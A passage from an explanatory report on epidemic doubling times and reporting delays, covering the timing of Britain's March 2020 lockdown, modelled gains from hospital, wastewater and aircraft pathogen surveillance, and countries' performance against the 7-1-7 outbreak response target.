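to the fit, where f is the distribution of delays and F(x) is the share of delays no longer than x. The corrected average for Britain was 5.1 days, with a standard deviation of 4.2. With that distribution and a 3-day doubling time, a plain average of the records would have come to only about 2.9 days.

The time from infection to symptoms was also hard to estimate, because few patients know when they caught the virus. Pellis and colleagues used records of 162 people who had been in Wuhan and had probably caught it there. They allowed any date of infection during each person's stay, but gave later dates more weight because the epidemic was growing. They estimated an average of 4.8 days. Together the two parts come to about 10 days in Britain and about 7.5 in Singapore.

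Pellis and colleagues compared these figures with what happened after the first restrictions. British cases kept growing at the same rate for about nine days after 13 March. The Italian comparison is less convincing because the preprint and the published version disagree about when growth began to slow. Both give a delay of about nine days, but in the preprint the delay is measured from the local lockdowns of 22 and 23 February, and in the published version it is measured from the national school closure on 5 March.

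### Why so little time was left

A restriction has to start early enough for growth to stop before hospitals fill up. Suppose daily intensive care admissions are at one-sixteenth of the level hospitals can handle. Admissions can then double four times before reaching that level, which takes 20 days at a 5-day doubling time and 12 days at a 3-day one. SPI-M-O estimated that any measure would take two to three weeks to affect these admissions. With a two-week lag, the government would have six days to decide in the slower epidemic, but would already be two days too late in the faster one.

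SPI-M-O concluded on 20 March that London would very likely run out of intensive care capacity by the end of the month, even if the government acted that day. Doubling hospital capacity would have delayed the shortage by only one doubling time. Because of the lag between infection and hospital admission, there was also no time to wait and see whether the measures already in force were enough. Pellis's group presented its nine-day estimate to the modellers on 23 March and regards it as key evidence for the lockdown. Ferguson gives more weight to the projections for London's hospitals. In both accounts, scientists are describing the influence of their own work.

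### Estimating infections from old hospital data

On 16 March, Ferguson's team received a count of 350 COVID-19 patients in English hospitals on 13 March. Patients had caught the virus on average about nine days before admission, so their infections were about 12 days old when the team received the count. If other reporting delays apply, the infections could have been 10 to 14 days old.

Imperial estimated at the time that 4.4% of infected people needed hospital treatment. Dividing 350 by 0.044 gives about 8,000 infections, but that is the number 10 to 14 days earlier. The delay formula converts it to current infections.

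| Age of the data | Current infections, 5-day doubling | Current infections, 3-day doubling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 32,000 | 80,000 | 2.5 |
| 12 days | 42,000 | 127,000 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 55,000 | 202,000 | 3.6 |

The same hospital count therefore gives anything from 32,000 to 202,000 infections. The older the data, the more a wrong doubling time distorts the result. Jewell and colleagues estimated with their Lancaster model that about 126,000 people had been infected by 20 March. Projecting that back to 16 March at the model's doubling time of 4.4 days gives about 67,000, between the middle two figures in the table. The share of infected people who needed hospital treatment later turned out to be nearer 3%, which raises every estimate in the table by almost half but leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

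SAGE estimated on 10 March that there were 5,000 to 10,000 cases, based on a similar calculation with deaths. Ferguson and a colleague assumed that one infected person in a hundred dies, so each death implied 100 infections about two weeks earlier. They also assumed that the epidemic had since grown tenfold. Tenfold growth in 14 days means a doubling time of 4.2 days, so the calculation used faster growth than SAGE's official range. In Ferguson's view, the result was still far too low because hospitals had probably missed many deaths.

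Missing hospital patients caused a larger error than the misjudged doubling time. On 11 March the most detailed national list of cases contained only 16 hospital patients with no link to travel. Even if that number had doubled every 3 days, it would have reached about 160 by 21 March, but hospitals reported 2,156 that day. The list was missing more than 90% of hospital cases, which Ferguson equates to about two weeks of epidemic growth.

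### What one week earlier would have changed

In June 2020 Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that restrictions a week earlier might have halved deaths up to then. Imperial's 2021 analysis of England's first wave tested this by modelling a lockdown on 16 March instead of 23 March, and estimated 48% fewer deaths up to the end of November 2020.

On 20 November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry, published its report on the government's decisions (The Week, *UK’s COVID lockdown delay led to 23 000 excess deaths inquiry concludes*, 2025). Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that the lockdown should have come one week earlier, which would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020. Firstpost's *23000 lives could have been saved* quotes the Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, as putting the reduction at 48%, which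 implies about 48,000 deaths in the first wave.

The two estimates are not independent, because the Inquiry's figure came from modelling by Ferguson's team, according to *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026). The same 48% is also given for two different end dates, July and November, although Ferguson says the autumn wave reduced the benefit of an earlier lockdown.

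The delay formula gives a larger effect. If infections doubled every 4 days, one week less growth would avert about 70% of them, whereas a 48% reduction corresponds to a doubling time of 7.4 days. Ferguson attributes the gap to the autumn, when an epidemic with fewer immune people would have grown slightly faster, but this cannot explain a reduction measured up to July. If growth had already slowed between 16 and 23 March, as critics of the Inquiry's figure say, that might explain the gap.

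### The objection from voluntary behaviour

The critics argue that many people had changed their behaviour before the lockdown, so the order itself achieved less than its supporters claim. The evidence that behaviour had changed is good. By the weekend of 21 and 22 March, the number of people passing through London's transport hubs had fallen by 80% to 90%, and a national survey found significant changes in behaviour. Johnston reported a broader complaint from Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, who in February 2026 accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact.

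The simulation changes the date when contacts fell. An earlier fall would have slowed the virus and saved lives whether people stayed at home by choice or by law. But like the US simulation, this one assumes that people would have complied equally a week earlier, which the model cannot test.

Voluntary changes may also not have gone far enough. On 23 March SAGE was unsure whether people were keeping apart enough to protect hospitals. Visits to shops had fallen less than travel, and the number of people in London's parks had tripled. The case figures that day could not show whether the changes were enough, because people infected over the preceding weekend would not reach hospital for another nine days or so.

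Comparisons with other countries provide some evidence for both sides. Sweden relied largely on recommendations, and Ferguson's team found that contacts there fell almost as much as in neighbouring Denmark, which used mandatory measures. But Sweden took longer to bring R below 1 and reduced it by less. Brazil had no national lockdown and did not bring its epidemic under control until autumn 2020. Countries differ in too many ways for either case to show what would have happened in Britain.

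Voluntary changes in behaviour affect how large the benefit of acting earlier is more than whether there is one. If infections in the week before the lockdown were still doubling every 4 days, acting a week earlier would have averted about 70% of them. If they were already doubling only every 14 days, it would have averted about 29%. The model's estimate of 48% lies between the two and is close to the 55% of deaths averted in the US simulation of a one-week change.

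The Inquiry thinks voluntary measures might have made the lockdown unnecessary if the advice to keep apart and isolate had come before 16 March, as BBC News reported in *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. Ferguson thinks nobody will ever know whether a more voluntary approach could have worked in Britain. He argues that, for it to work, people would have had to cut their contacts by about as much as they did under the lockdown.

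## Detecting the next outbreak from hospitals, wastewater and airports

Since 2020, researchers and governments have proposed systems that would look for new pathogens continuously, before anyone suspects an outbreak. Hospitals would test patients with severe infections for whole families of viruses, such as coronaviruses. Laboratories would test sewage for pathogens' genetic material. Airports would test sick passengers or the wastewater from aircraft. The US government has proposed spending $5.3 billion over seven to ten years on early warning and real-time monitoring. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much sooner such systems would find an outbreak. *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a model to estimate this.

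### A formula for the size of an outbreak at detection

Liu and colleagues describe a detection system with three numbers. The first, p, is the share of infected people whom the system tests, which for hospital monitoring is the share who become ill enough to be admitted. The second, d, is the detection threshold, the number of infected people the system must find before it raises an alarm. The third, g, is the delay between when the last person needed to reach that threshold is infected and when the system raises the alarm. They measure g in generations, where one generation is the time from a person's infection to the infections that person causes.

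The model is a branching process, a simulation that starts with one infected person and adds one generation at a time. Each person infects a random number of others, with an average of R. Most infect few people and some infect many. The system detects each new infection with probability p. Once it has found d people, the outbreak runs for another g generations, and the simulation then counts everyone infected so far.

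A short formula gives nearly the same answer. If the system finds a share p of infected people, it finds one for every 1/p infections on average, so it needs d/p infections to find d people. During the delay the total keeps growing. The total after several generations is 1 + R + R² and so on, which multiplies by almost exactly R with each further generation once the outbreak is large. After g generations it has therefore grown by a factor of R^g, and

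infections at detection ≈ d × R^g / p

The factor R^g is the delay formula with time counted in generations. For COVID-19, Liu and colleagues put the hospitalisation rate at 3% and R at 2.5. Suppose that hospitals raise an alarm after four matching patients, three generations after the fourth patient's infection (both figures are invented). Four patients correspond to about 133 infections, and that number grows 15.6-fold over three generations. The table shows what happens when one of the numbers changes.

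| Change to the example | Infections at detection |
|---|---|
| None | 2,080 |
| Alarm after two patients instead of four | 1,040 |
| System finds 6% of infections instead of 3% | 1,040 |
| Delay of two generations instead of three | 830 |
| R of 3 instead of 2.5 | 3,600 |

Halving the threshold or doubling the share of people tested gains one doubling time, and removing one generation of delay gains slightly more.

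Hospitals miss mild infections and see severe ones late, but they can detect an outbreak from only a few cases. People shed the virus into sewage within days of infection, whether or not they feel ill. But a treatment plant can sample only a tiny part of the flow, so wastewater monitoring detects the virus only once a large enough share of the population is infected, which takes more infections in a larger city.

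Liu and colleagues estimated the share of people who must be newly infected each day for wastewater testing to detect the virus. They used 1,687 samples that other researchers had collected at 353 places in 40 US states in early 2020. At 47 of the places, reported cases were higher on every day with a positive sample than on any day with a negative one, so the threshold had to lie in between. The median threshold was 2.5 reported cases a day per 100,000 people, which they multiplied by 5.7 to allow for unreported cases. The threshold is then about 93 new infections a day in an area of 650,000 people and about 4 in an area of 30,000, the median size worldwide. Wastewater testing therefore detects an outbreak 4.4 doublings sooner if it starts in the smaller area.

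### What monitoring would have gained in Wuhan

The first report of a cluster of pneumonia cases reached Wuhan's health authorities on 29 December 2019. Liu and colleagues compared estimates of how many people had COVID-19 by then with 100 simulated outbreaks for each detection system.

| System | Average infections at detection | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Actual detection | 3,413 | 161 |
| Hospital monitoring | 2,292 | 76 |
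| Wastewater monitoring | 4,575 | 523 |

Hospital monitoring would have detected the outbreak about three days (0.43 weeks) earlier than doctors did. Wastewater monitoring would have detected it later than doctors at the assumed 650,000 people per treatment plant, but earlier with fewer than 480,000 people per plant. Testing sick air passengers would have gained no time, since few people travel while they are ill.

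The three-day gain depends on the model's growth rate. The real outbreak was 1.5 times as large when it was detected as it would have been if hospital monitoring had found it, a difference of 0.57 doublings. A gain of three days therefore implies a doubling time of about 5.2 days. If infections in Wuhan doubled every 2.4 days, as the traveller-based study of early 2020 estimated, the gain would be less than a day and a half.

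The direction of the result is less certain than its statistics suggest. Liu and colleagues report a p-value of about two in a billion for the difference between hospital monitoring and actual detection, but that is for a difference between averages over 100 runs. The standard deviations across individual runs are ten times the standard errors, at about 760 infections for hospital monitoring and 1,610 for the estimates of the real outbreak, so the two ranges overlap widely. The estimate for the real outbreak also depends on which reconstructed epidemics are included. At least six people were in hospital with COVID-19 by 29 December, and to match this, Liu and colleagues used only the quarter of the epidemics with the most cases and hospitalisations. If the real outbreak was smaller than these, hospital monitoring would have had less of an advantage, or none.

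Liu and colleagues tested the model by using it to predict when each of the 50 US states would find its first COVID-19 case. They simulated a growing stream of infected travellers, gave each a 10% chance of being found, and assumed a delay of 12 days for symptoms and laboratory work. They could not estimate the 10% from data, so they chose a value between the hospitalisation rate (3%) and the share of infected people with symptoms (55%). The predictions were wrong by 0.97 weeks on average. This is reasonable for a simple model, but the error is about twice the gain the model gives for Wuhan. The test also covers only the detection of travellers.

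The tests of the model's wastewater estimates are weak. In New Haven, Connecticut, virus levels in wastewater rose one to four days before hospital admissions did. This fits the model's prediction, but the prediction ranged from 0.8 weeks after admissions to three weeks before.

### Diseases with larger gains

Liu and colleagues also ran the model for mpox, polio, Ebola and the 2009 influenza pandemic. Hospital monitoring works best for diseases like Ebola, which put a large share of patients in hospital. Wastewater monitoring works best for polio, because most infected people never need a hospital but still shed the virus. Wastewater monitoring would have found the 2013–2014 polio outbreak when it was 52% smaller, about one doubling earlier. Testing air passengers was best only for a few hypothetical diseases that spread fast, take a long time to put people in hospital and hardly appear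 in sewage.

The largest gain in time is for HIV/AIDS, which hospital monitoring would have found 110 weeks earlier, but this result reflects how slowly HIV spreads and is not separate evidence that hospital monitoring works well for it. For most of these diseases, nobody knows how many people had them when doctors first noticed them, so Liu and colleagues modelled ordinary detection as hospital monitoring that finds only 0.67 times as many patients, a value they chose because it reproduces the Wuhan figures. By the formula, hospital monitoring then always finds an outbreak at about two-thirds of the size, 0.58 doublings sooner, whatever the disease. For COVID-19 that is three days. The 110 weeks for HIV corresponds to a doubling time of more than three and a half years.

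The model leaves out several things that would matter in practice. It has no false alarms, although the threshold d exists largely to prevent them. It assumes that the system already operates where the outbreak begins and that its tests can detect the pathogen. It also omits the response delay after detection. Liu and colleagues point out that a positive hospital test shows that the pathogen makes people seriously ill, while a positive wastewater sample usually does not. Officials might therefore wait longer before acting on the wastewater result.

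### How often to sample

Olejarz, Oliveira Roster and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal environmental testing frequency for outbreak surveillance*, calculate how often a wastewater plant should test its water. In their model, new pathogens arrive at random times, λ of them per day on average, and each then grows exponentially at rate k. Staff take a sample every τ days, and each sample costs c₁. Each sample has a small chance q of picking up any one infection, so a larger outbreak is easier to detect. Once a sample detects the outbreak, an intervention stops it immediately, and every infection up to that point costs c₂.

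Sampling too often wastes money on tests, and sampling too rarely lets outbreaks grow. To find the balance, one needs the size of an outbreak at detection. A sample taken when n people are infected detects the outbreak with a probability of about q × n. The earlier samples also had a chance, but a smaller one, and the chances of all samples so far add up to roughly q × n / (k × τ). Detection tends to come when this sum reaches one, which gives a typical size of k × τ / q. Halving the interval between samples thus halves the outbreak. The total cost per day is

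c₁ / τ + λ × c₂ × k × τ / q

and it is lowest when the two terms are equal. The best number of samples per day is then

√(λ × c₂ × k / (c₁ × q))

Olejarz and colleagues use a growth rate of 0.1 (a doubling time of about seven days, if the unit is a day), a q of 1%, and one new pathogen every 1,000 days. If a sample costs as much as one infection, their formula gives a sampling interval of 10 days and an outbreak size of about 100 infections at detection. If an infection costs 100 times as much as a sample, the interval falls to one day.

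The square root makes the result fairly robust, so someone who overestimates the cost of an infection fourfold will sample only twice as often as necessary. A more sensitive test calls for fewer samples because each one already finds smaller outbreaks.

Sampling too rarely is a worse error than sampling too often, however. When Olejarz and colleagues allowed for a range of possible pathogens, the cost rose steeply once sampling fell below the best frequency, because a rare pathogen that grows very fast can cause an enormous outbreak between two samples. They also found that the best frequency rises if the cost of an outbreak increases with the square of its size, or if an infection sometimes survives the intervention.

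Olejarz and colleagues assume an immediate response to detection, and this assumption matters more than their treatment of it suggests. They propose to allow for a delay by multiplying the cost of an infection by a constant, but growth during the delay depends on the pathogen. Over a 14-day delay, an outbreak that doubles every seven days grows 4-fold, which doubles the best sampling frequency. One that doubles every three days grows 25-fold, which makes the best frequency five times as high. A slow response is therefore a reason to sample more often, especially for fast-spreading diseases. The calculation also minimises the average cost over an unlimited time, whereas a health department with a ten-year budget may face no new pathogen or one very bad one. They suggest that the department should sample more often to guard against the second case.

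### Where to sample when capacity is short

Most health agencies cannot test everywhere, so they choose a fixed set of clinics or laboratories, called sentinels, and collect data from them every week. One such network in England covers almost a third of general practices. In *Adaptive Sequential Surveillance of Infectious Diseases Under Limited Sampling Capacity* (October 2026), statisticians at the University of Cambridge compare using fixed sites with moving the tests around as results come in. They simulated an epidemic on a grid of 169 places over 60 weeks, with capacity to test in only 25 or 35 of them each week.

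After six weeks of random sampling, a statistical model used the results to estimate the probability that more than 10% of people in each place would test positive the following week. Places with a high probability were more likely to be chosen for testing. The statisticians reserved a tenth or a fifth of the selection for exploration, because testing only where infections are expected will miss outbreaks elsewhere. The best version explored the "frontier", places that still looked safe but had high-risk neighbours. The table gives the results for 35 places a week.

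| Choice of places | Detected within one week | Detected within two weeks | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk places and their neighbours | 40% | 60% | 1.0 weeks |
| Random each week | 19% | 35% | 1.8 weeks |
| The same 35 every week | 19% | 21% | 0.1 weeks |

The fixed network has by far the shortest average delay, but it is the worst system. It found outbreaks almost immediately in the 35 places it covered, a fifth of the total, and found none elsewhere. The average leaves out the outbreaks the network missed, so a published detection delay means little without the share of outbreaks detected.

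Choosing the places adaptively also distorts the data, since high-risk places appear too often in the sample. The statisticians corrected for this by giving more weight to places that were unlikely to be chosen, which reduced the bias slightly in some versions and hardly affected detection. The comparison is a simulation of one wave, with equal testing in every place, and it counts an outbreak only when more than 10% of people test positive. This suits an established disease such as influenza, which has a test and spreads between neighbouring places. A new pathogen would need to be detected long before 10% of people tested positive.

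### How sensitive a system has to be

Suppose that a health authority wants to find a new disease before 1% of the population has caught it. Doctor's visits and many other signals depend on how many people have been infected recently, so it needs to know what incidence to expect by then. Kaufman (2023), in *Weekly Incidence vs Cumulative Infections*, gives the answer for the period before anyone changes their behaviour. Cumulative infections c grow as e^(kt). Incidence i is the rate at which they increase, which is k × e^(kt). Dividing one by the other gives

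i / c = k = ln 2 / T

Incidence is thus a fixed share of cumulative infections, and the share is larger for faster epidemics. When a disease that doubles weekly has infected 1% of people, new infections are occurring at a rate of 0.69% of the population per week. (The number infected over the past seven days is 0.5%, because the rate was lower at the start of the week.) When a disease that doubles every four weeks reaches the same 1%, the rate is only 0.17% per week, because its infections are spread over months.

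Signals also arrive late. If the data describe infections from D days ago, the ratio of the visible incidence to today's cumulative infections is

i(t − D) / c(t) = k × e^(−kD)

The table applies this formula, which Kaufman derives in *Weekly Incidence Including Delay* (2023), to the moment when 1% of people have been infected. It shows visible incidence as a percentage of the population per week.

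| Delay | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 7 days | Doubling every 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.62 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 7 days | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 11 days | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 14 days | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The lowest figure in each row is the incidence the system must be able to detect to catch all three epidemics in time. Without a delay, the slowest epidemic, which doubles every four weeks, sets this requirement because it produces the weakest signal. A delay weakens the signal from a fast epidemic far more, but a system sensitive enough for the slowest epidemic will still catch one that doubles every three days if its data are no more than about 11 days old. Kaufman concludes that delay matters less for the design than he had expected.

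Two conditions limit this result. The fast epidemic leaves less time to act, so Kaufman argues that the 11 days must also cover the time a response takes. An authority that needs a week to introduce restrictions can allow only four days for detection. The result also holds only for signals that depend on current incidence. Kaufman thinks that detection by sequencing wastewater depends mainly on the total number of times the pathogen has appeared in the data, which follows cumulative infections. With a delay of D and a doubling time of T, the data then reflect a share 2^(−D/T) of infections. For an 11-day delay, that is 76% if the epidemic doubles every 28 days and 8% if it doubles every three. For this kind of system, the fast epidemic sets the requirement, and shortening the delay is valuable.

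### Telling early growth from a flat background

Tests can recognise a pathogen only if it resembles a known one. To find unfamiliar pathogens, the Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium proposed in 2021 to sequence all the genetic material in wastewater and waterways around the world and look for anything that departs from its usual frequency. A virus unknown to science would still be detectable by its exponential growth. But an outbreak is easiest to stop when there have been only a handful of detections, which are too few to give much evidence of growth.

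A genetic sequence that turns up 0, 1, 1 and 2 times in four weekly samples is only weak evidence of an outbreak. If infections doubled every week, the expected detections would be in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 8, and four detections would produce this series 12% of the time. On a flat background, where each detection is equally likely to fall in any week, they would produce it 4.7% of the time. The series is therefore 2.6 times as likely under growth. If one in a hundred such sequences belongs to a real outbreak, the chance that this one does rises from 1% to about 2.6%. A system that follows thousands of sequences would find many such series by chance.

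In this example, each detection multiplies the odds of growth over a flat background by about 1.3 on average, so the evidence favours growth by 20 to 1 after about 12 detections in four weeks. Going from 4 detections to 12 takes about 1.6 doublings, or 11 days. If infections double every four weeks, the four-week series is almost flat, and reaching the same confidence takes about 160 detections, or 12 spread over 16 weeks. Slow epidemics therefore give a weak signal and also take the longest to distinguish from a steady background.

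Real data are noisier than this. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Cost Estimate MVP* (2024), which estimates the cost of wastewater sequencing, models the expected number of viral sequences as growing exponentially. It then adds the random variation that any small count has, and further variation for all other differences between samples. With an average of four viral sequences per sample, counting noise alone would leave only 2% of samples with none, but 20% would have none if the extra variation were as large as the average itself. Sequencing each sample more deeply reduces the counting noise, but only more samples or more places can average out the extra variation.

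Researchers can also get around the small numbers by making assumptions, but the results then depend heavily on those assumptions. Bao, Zhang and Niu (2020), in *What Can We Learn from the Travelers Data in Detecting Disease Outbreaks*, used COVID-19 cases among travellers leaving Wuhan, Italy, Iran, Egypt and the United States to estimate how fast the epidemic was growing in each place. For all five, they could conclude within three days of the first exported case that the growth rate was above 0.1 per day, a doubling time of less than a week. This took nine cases from Italy, three from the United States, two each from Wuhan and Iran, and one from Egypt.

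A single case cannot show growth by itself. The conclusion about Egypt assumes that its epidemic began with one infected person on 14 February, the day of its first confirmed case. Under that assumption, infections must have multiplied quickly for a traveller to carry the virus abroad two weeks later. If 100 people were already infected on 14 February, slower growth explains the same case. Bao and colleagues tested this and found that assuming 100 or 1,000 initial infections fitted the domestic data better for Egypt, Italy and the United States. They conclude that a high estimate from travellers can mean either fast growth or many missed early cases.

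### Wastewater from aircraft

Aircraft wastewater can reveal an outbreak in a country that does little testing of its own. *Evaluating the theoretical performance of aircraft wastewater monitoring* (Shingleton, Lilley and Wade, 2023) simulated this for the UK Health Security Agency. In the simulation, an epidemic begins with one infection in a country of a million people, and one flight a day carries 100 to 400 passengers from there to the UK. A laboratory tests the wastewater from every flight and finds the virus if at least one infected passenger defecates on board and sheds the virus in their stool. Surveys suggest that about 13% of passengers defecate on a short flight and 36% on a long one, and perhaps 30% to 60% of infected people shed the virus. An infected passenger who is past the first, latent stage has about a one in six chance of being detected.

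In 10,000 simulations, the median delay between the first infected arrival and detection in wastewater was 17 days, and half of the delays fell between 7 and 28 days. By the time of detection, the UK had a median of about 25 infections, including the arrivals. Detection took two days longer with nose or throat swabs from a random 20% of passengers and a test that detects 85% of infections. To do better than wastewater in most simulations, border staff would have had to swab 30% of passengers with this test, or 20% with one that detects more than 95%.

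These figures favour the method in some ways. They leave out laboratory processing time, which adds to the delay, and the simulated monitoring covers the one route that carries the virus. The simulated epidemic grows fairly slowly, doubling roughly every six to eight days. A faster virus would be detected sooner, so the 17-day figure would not apply to it.

Aircraft monitoring gives the destination a useful warning, but the warning comes late for anyone hoping to contain the outbreak at its source. With about 250 passengers a day from a population of one million, an infected person has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being on a given day's flight. If a sixth of infected passengers are detected, about 2,500 people in the country of origin are infectious or still shedding the virus when the alarm comes. The median detection came 94 days after the epidemic began there.

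In *Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks*, St-Onge, Davis and colleagues (2025) extended the question to the whole world with the same kind of simulation that dated the start of COVID-19 in US states. They simulated monitoring at 20 busy airports across all regions and assumed that each detectable passenger arriving there had a 16% chance of being found, which corresponds to testing about half of international flights. The simulated virus doubled every 3.4 days.

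The time to first detection depended strongly on where the outbreak began, averaging 14 days for Geneva, 67 days for Kalemie in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and about 100 days for some places in Central Africa. Detection takes longer in these African locations because few people fly internationally from them, and sometimes the virus has to spread to a second country before it reaches a monitored airport. The extra 53 days for Kalemie compared with Geneva are enough for 15 doublings if nothing slows the growth, though St-Onge and colleagues note that doctors would probably notice such a large outbreak first. Wherever the outbreak began, a few dozen infected people had already travelled abroad by the first detection.

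St-Onge and colleagues also found that the time to detection t and the doubling time T obey a simple rule,

t / T + log₂ T = constant

so an epidemic that takes twice as long to double is detected one doubling earlier. During each doubling of a slow epidemic, infected people have more days on which to fly, and the network gets more chances to find one. In the model of Olejarz and colleagues, the outbreak's size at detection is likewise proportional to its growth rate. The share of flights tested matters much less, since halving it costs only about one doubling time.

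Adding airports helps little beyond a certain number. The 20-airport network was about 20% slower than a network covering every international airport, and doubling its size gained less than 10%. Choosing different airports can improve detection in some regions but slow it in others. This happened when St-Onge and colleagues selected airports for outbreaks that begin in Africa. Many of those airports were in Europe, and Paris Charles de Gaulle ranked second, because so many flights from Africa land there.

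They then tested the simulated network on the Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus, which spread from south-east England in the autumn of 2020. The British government first reported the variant on 14 December. The network would have detected it on about 29 October, or 13 November if it tested a quarter as many flights. That 15-day delay is about two doublings of the variant, as the rule for sensitivity predicts.

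The lead of more than six weeks is the time between a first detection and a public announcement, but a laboratory that found a few Alpha genomes in October 2020 would have had no reason to single them out from the many other variants in circulation. To be useful, the network has to show where the variant came from and that it spreads faster. St-Onge and colleagues estimate that it would have needed about 20 detections to identify Britain as the source. It would probably have reached that number by 5 December, nine days before the actual announcement, which is about one doubling of the variant. By 14 December the estimate of Alpha's transmission advantage would have ranged from 25% to 91%, against a true value of 55% in the simulation.

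### Monitoring already in operation

Fixed networks of clinics and laboratories remain the most common form of surveillance in 2026, according to the Cambridge statisticians. Community wastewater testing has been used longest for polio, where it helps health authorities find and control the virus. Since 2020, public health laboratories have also used it to follow COVID-19, influenza, norovirus and mpox. All these diseases are caused by viruses with known genetic sequences, and in most cases laboratories were tracking a disease that doctors had already identified.

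Testing aircraft wastewater has worked on a small scale. Tests on repatriation flights during the pandemic correctly showed whether anyone on board had COVID-19 about 84% of the time. The flights carried nearly five infected passengers on average, which made detection easier than if there had been only one. After allowing for this, St-Onge and colleagues estimate a 51% chance of detecting each infected passenger, with a range of 28% to 72%, and think even this may be too high. Many countries have adopted aircraft monitoring to replace border tests, but a coordinated global network was still only a plan when their study appeared in 2025.

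Untargeted sequencing is also still developing. The Nucleic Acid Observatory continues under the name SecureBio Detection, and its researchers have published a method for estimating how many infections must occur before wastewater sequencing detects a virus (SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe*). In 2023 Liu and colleagues wrote that pilot projects had searched for new pathogens at hospitals, sewage plants and airports, but that nobody had done so at scale. Estimates of how much time such systems would save therefore still come from simulations and reconstructions of past outbreaks.

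## The 7-1-7 target and the timing of real outbreaks

Since 2021, a growing number of health ministries have recorded the delays in real outbreaks and compared them with a common standard, the 7-1-7 target. Under the target, a country should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the public health authority responsible for action within 1 day, and complete seven early response actions within 7 more days. The seven actions are to start an investigation, assess the risk, confirm the cause in a laboratory, begin treating patients safely, begin countermeasures such as vaccination, inform the public, and set up a body to coordinate the work.

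A team from Resolve to Save Lives, a non-profit public health organisation, proposed the 7-1-7 target in The Lancet in 2021. Before that, countries mostly measured their readiness by scoring what they had. The Joint External Evaluation, the World Health Organization's (WHO) main tool for this, scores countries from 1 to 5 on 49 indicators, such as whether they have a network and protocols for reporting disease. A good score does not show how quickly clinics, laboratories and officials will work together in an outbreak. In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) asked officials in five countries what had slowed or helped their responses to past outbreaks. Of the 291 factors the officials named, 40 matched no indicator in the evaluation. These included armed conflict, poor mobile phone coverage and communities that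 distrusted health workers.

According to Resolve to Save Lives' *7-1-7*, WHO's Africa office has adopted the target in its strategy for 2022 to 2030, and WHO added it to its framework for national emergency response in October 2025. WHO also recommends an early action review, which scores a response against the target, for every outbreak of public health significance. One in four countries use the target or are preparing to, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *The 7-1-7 target*.

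The target allows 15 days for every disease, but in that time an outbreak that doubles every 3 days grows 32-fold, while one that doubles every 28 days grows by less than half.

### How officials date an outbreak

The date of emergence is the day the first known patient fell ill if the disease is normally absent, or the day cases rose by a set amount above their usual level if it is always present. Detection is the first record of the event in any system, and notification is the first report to the responsible authority. The response stage ends when officials complete the last of the seven actions. The clock starts with symptoms, so it leaves out the days between the first infection and the first illness.

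Investigators usually work out the date of emergence afterwards, and it moves back as they find earlier cases. Uganda confirmed an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, on 20 September 2022. *The geography of waiting* reports that investigators later found patients who had fallen ill as early as 8 August, a detection delay of about six weeks. Of 43 early patients, 26 had first gone to private clinics with weak links to the surveillance system. A less thorough investigation would have recorded a shorter delay.

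Officials also have to decide whether to time an outbreak from its start or from its arrival in their country. In May 2026 another Ebola virus, Bundibugyo, reached Uganda from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues (2026), in *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness*, counted from 8 May, when the earliest confirmed patient crossed the border. A community leader alerted the health ministry on 14 May, and officials completed the last early action on 16 May. Uganda took 6 days to detect the outbreak, less than 1 to notify and 2 to respond, and met all three targets. This is a reasonable way to judge Uganda's own system, but the 6 days exclude any earlier spread in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

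### How often countries meet the target

Bochner and colleagues reviewed 41 outbreaks and other health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. Officials reconstructed the dates from records and then checked them at a workshop. Of these events, 22 (54%) met the detection target, 29 (71%) the notification target and 20 (49%) the response target. Only 11 (27%) met all three. The table shows how much the results differed between types of disease.

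| Type of event | Events | Median days to detect | Median days to complete response | Events meeting all three targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral haemorrhagic fevers | 11 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Vaccine-preventable diseases | 10 | 16 | 31 | 0 |
| Respiratory diseases | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Food- and waterborne diseases | 5 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Diseases spread by insects and ticks | 5 | 38 | 4 | 1 |
| Other events | 4 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
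| All | 41 | 6 | 8 | 11 |

The response stage missed its target most often, with 21 failures compared with 19 for detection. Officials took the first response action within a day of notification in 80% of events, and the delays came from completing the other six actions.

The countries chose events to represent the threats they face and graded their own performance, so the percentages do not estimate how often countries in general meet the target.

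Larger datasets give a different order. In Thailand, health officials recorded 1,435 events in 2024 and 2025. Among events with usable dates, they met the detection target in 85%, the response target in 83% and the notification target in 73%, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*. In the African region, *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) found that detection was the weakest stage in 83 outbreaks in 2024, with only 40% detected in time. But it used a threshold of under 3 days and counted detection as the first patient's arrival at a health facility. In at least three-quarters of the same outbreaks, the first patient reached a facility within 7 days. Which stage seems to fail most often therefore depends partly on the threshold.

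Missing records probably make performance look better than it is. Only 60% of the Thai events had the dates needed to time the response. Liberian officials scored 134 of 138 events, and *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* attributes the four omissions mainly to severe laboratory delays. Leaving out four events hardly changes Liberia's average, but the slowest responses may be missing from other countries' records for the same reason.

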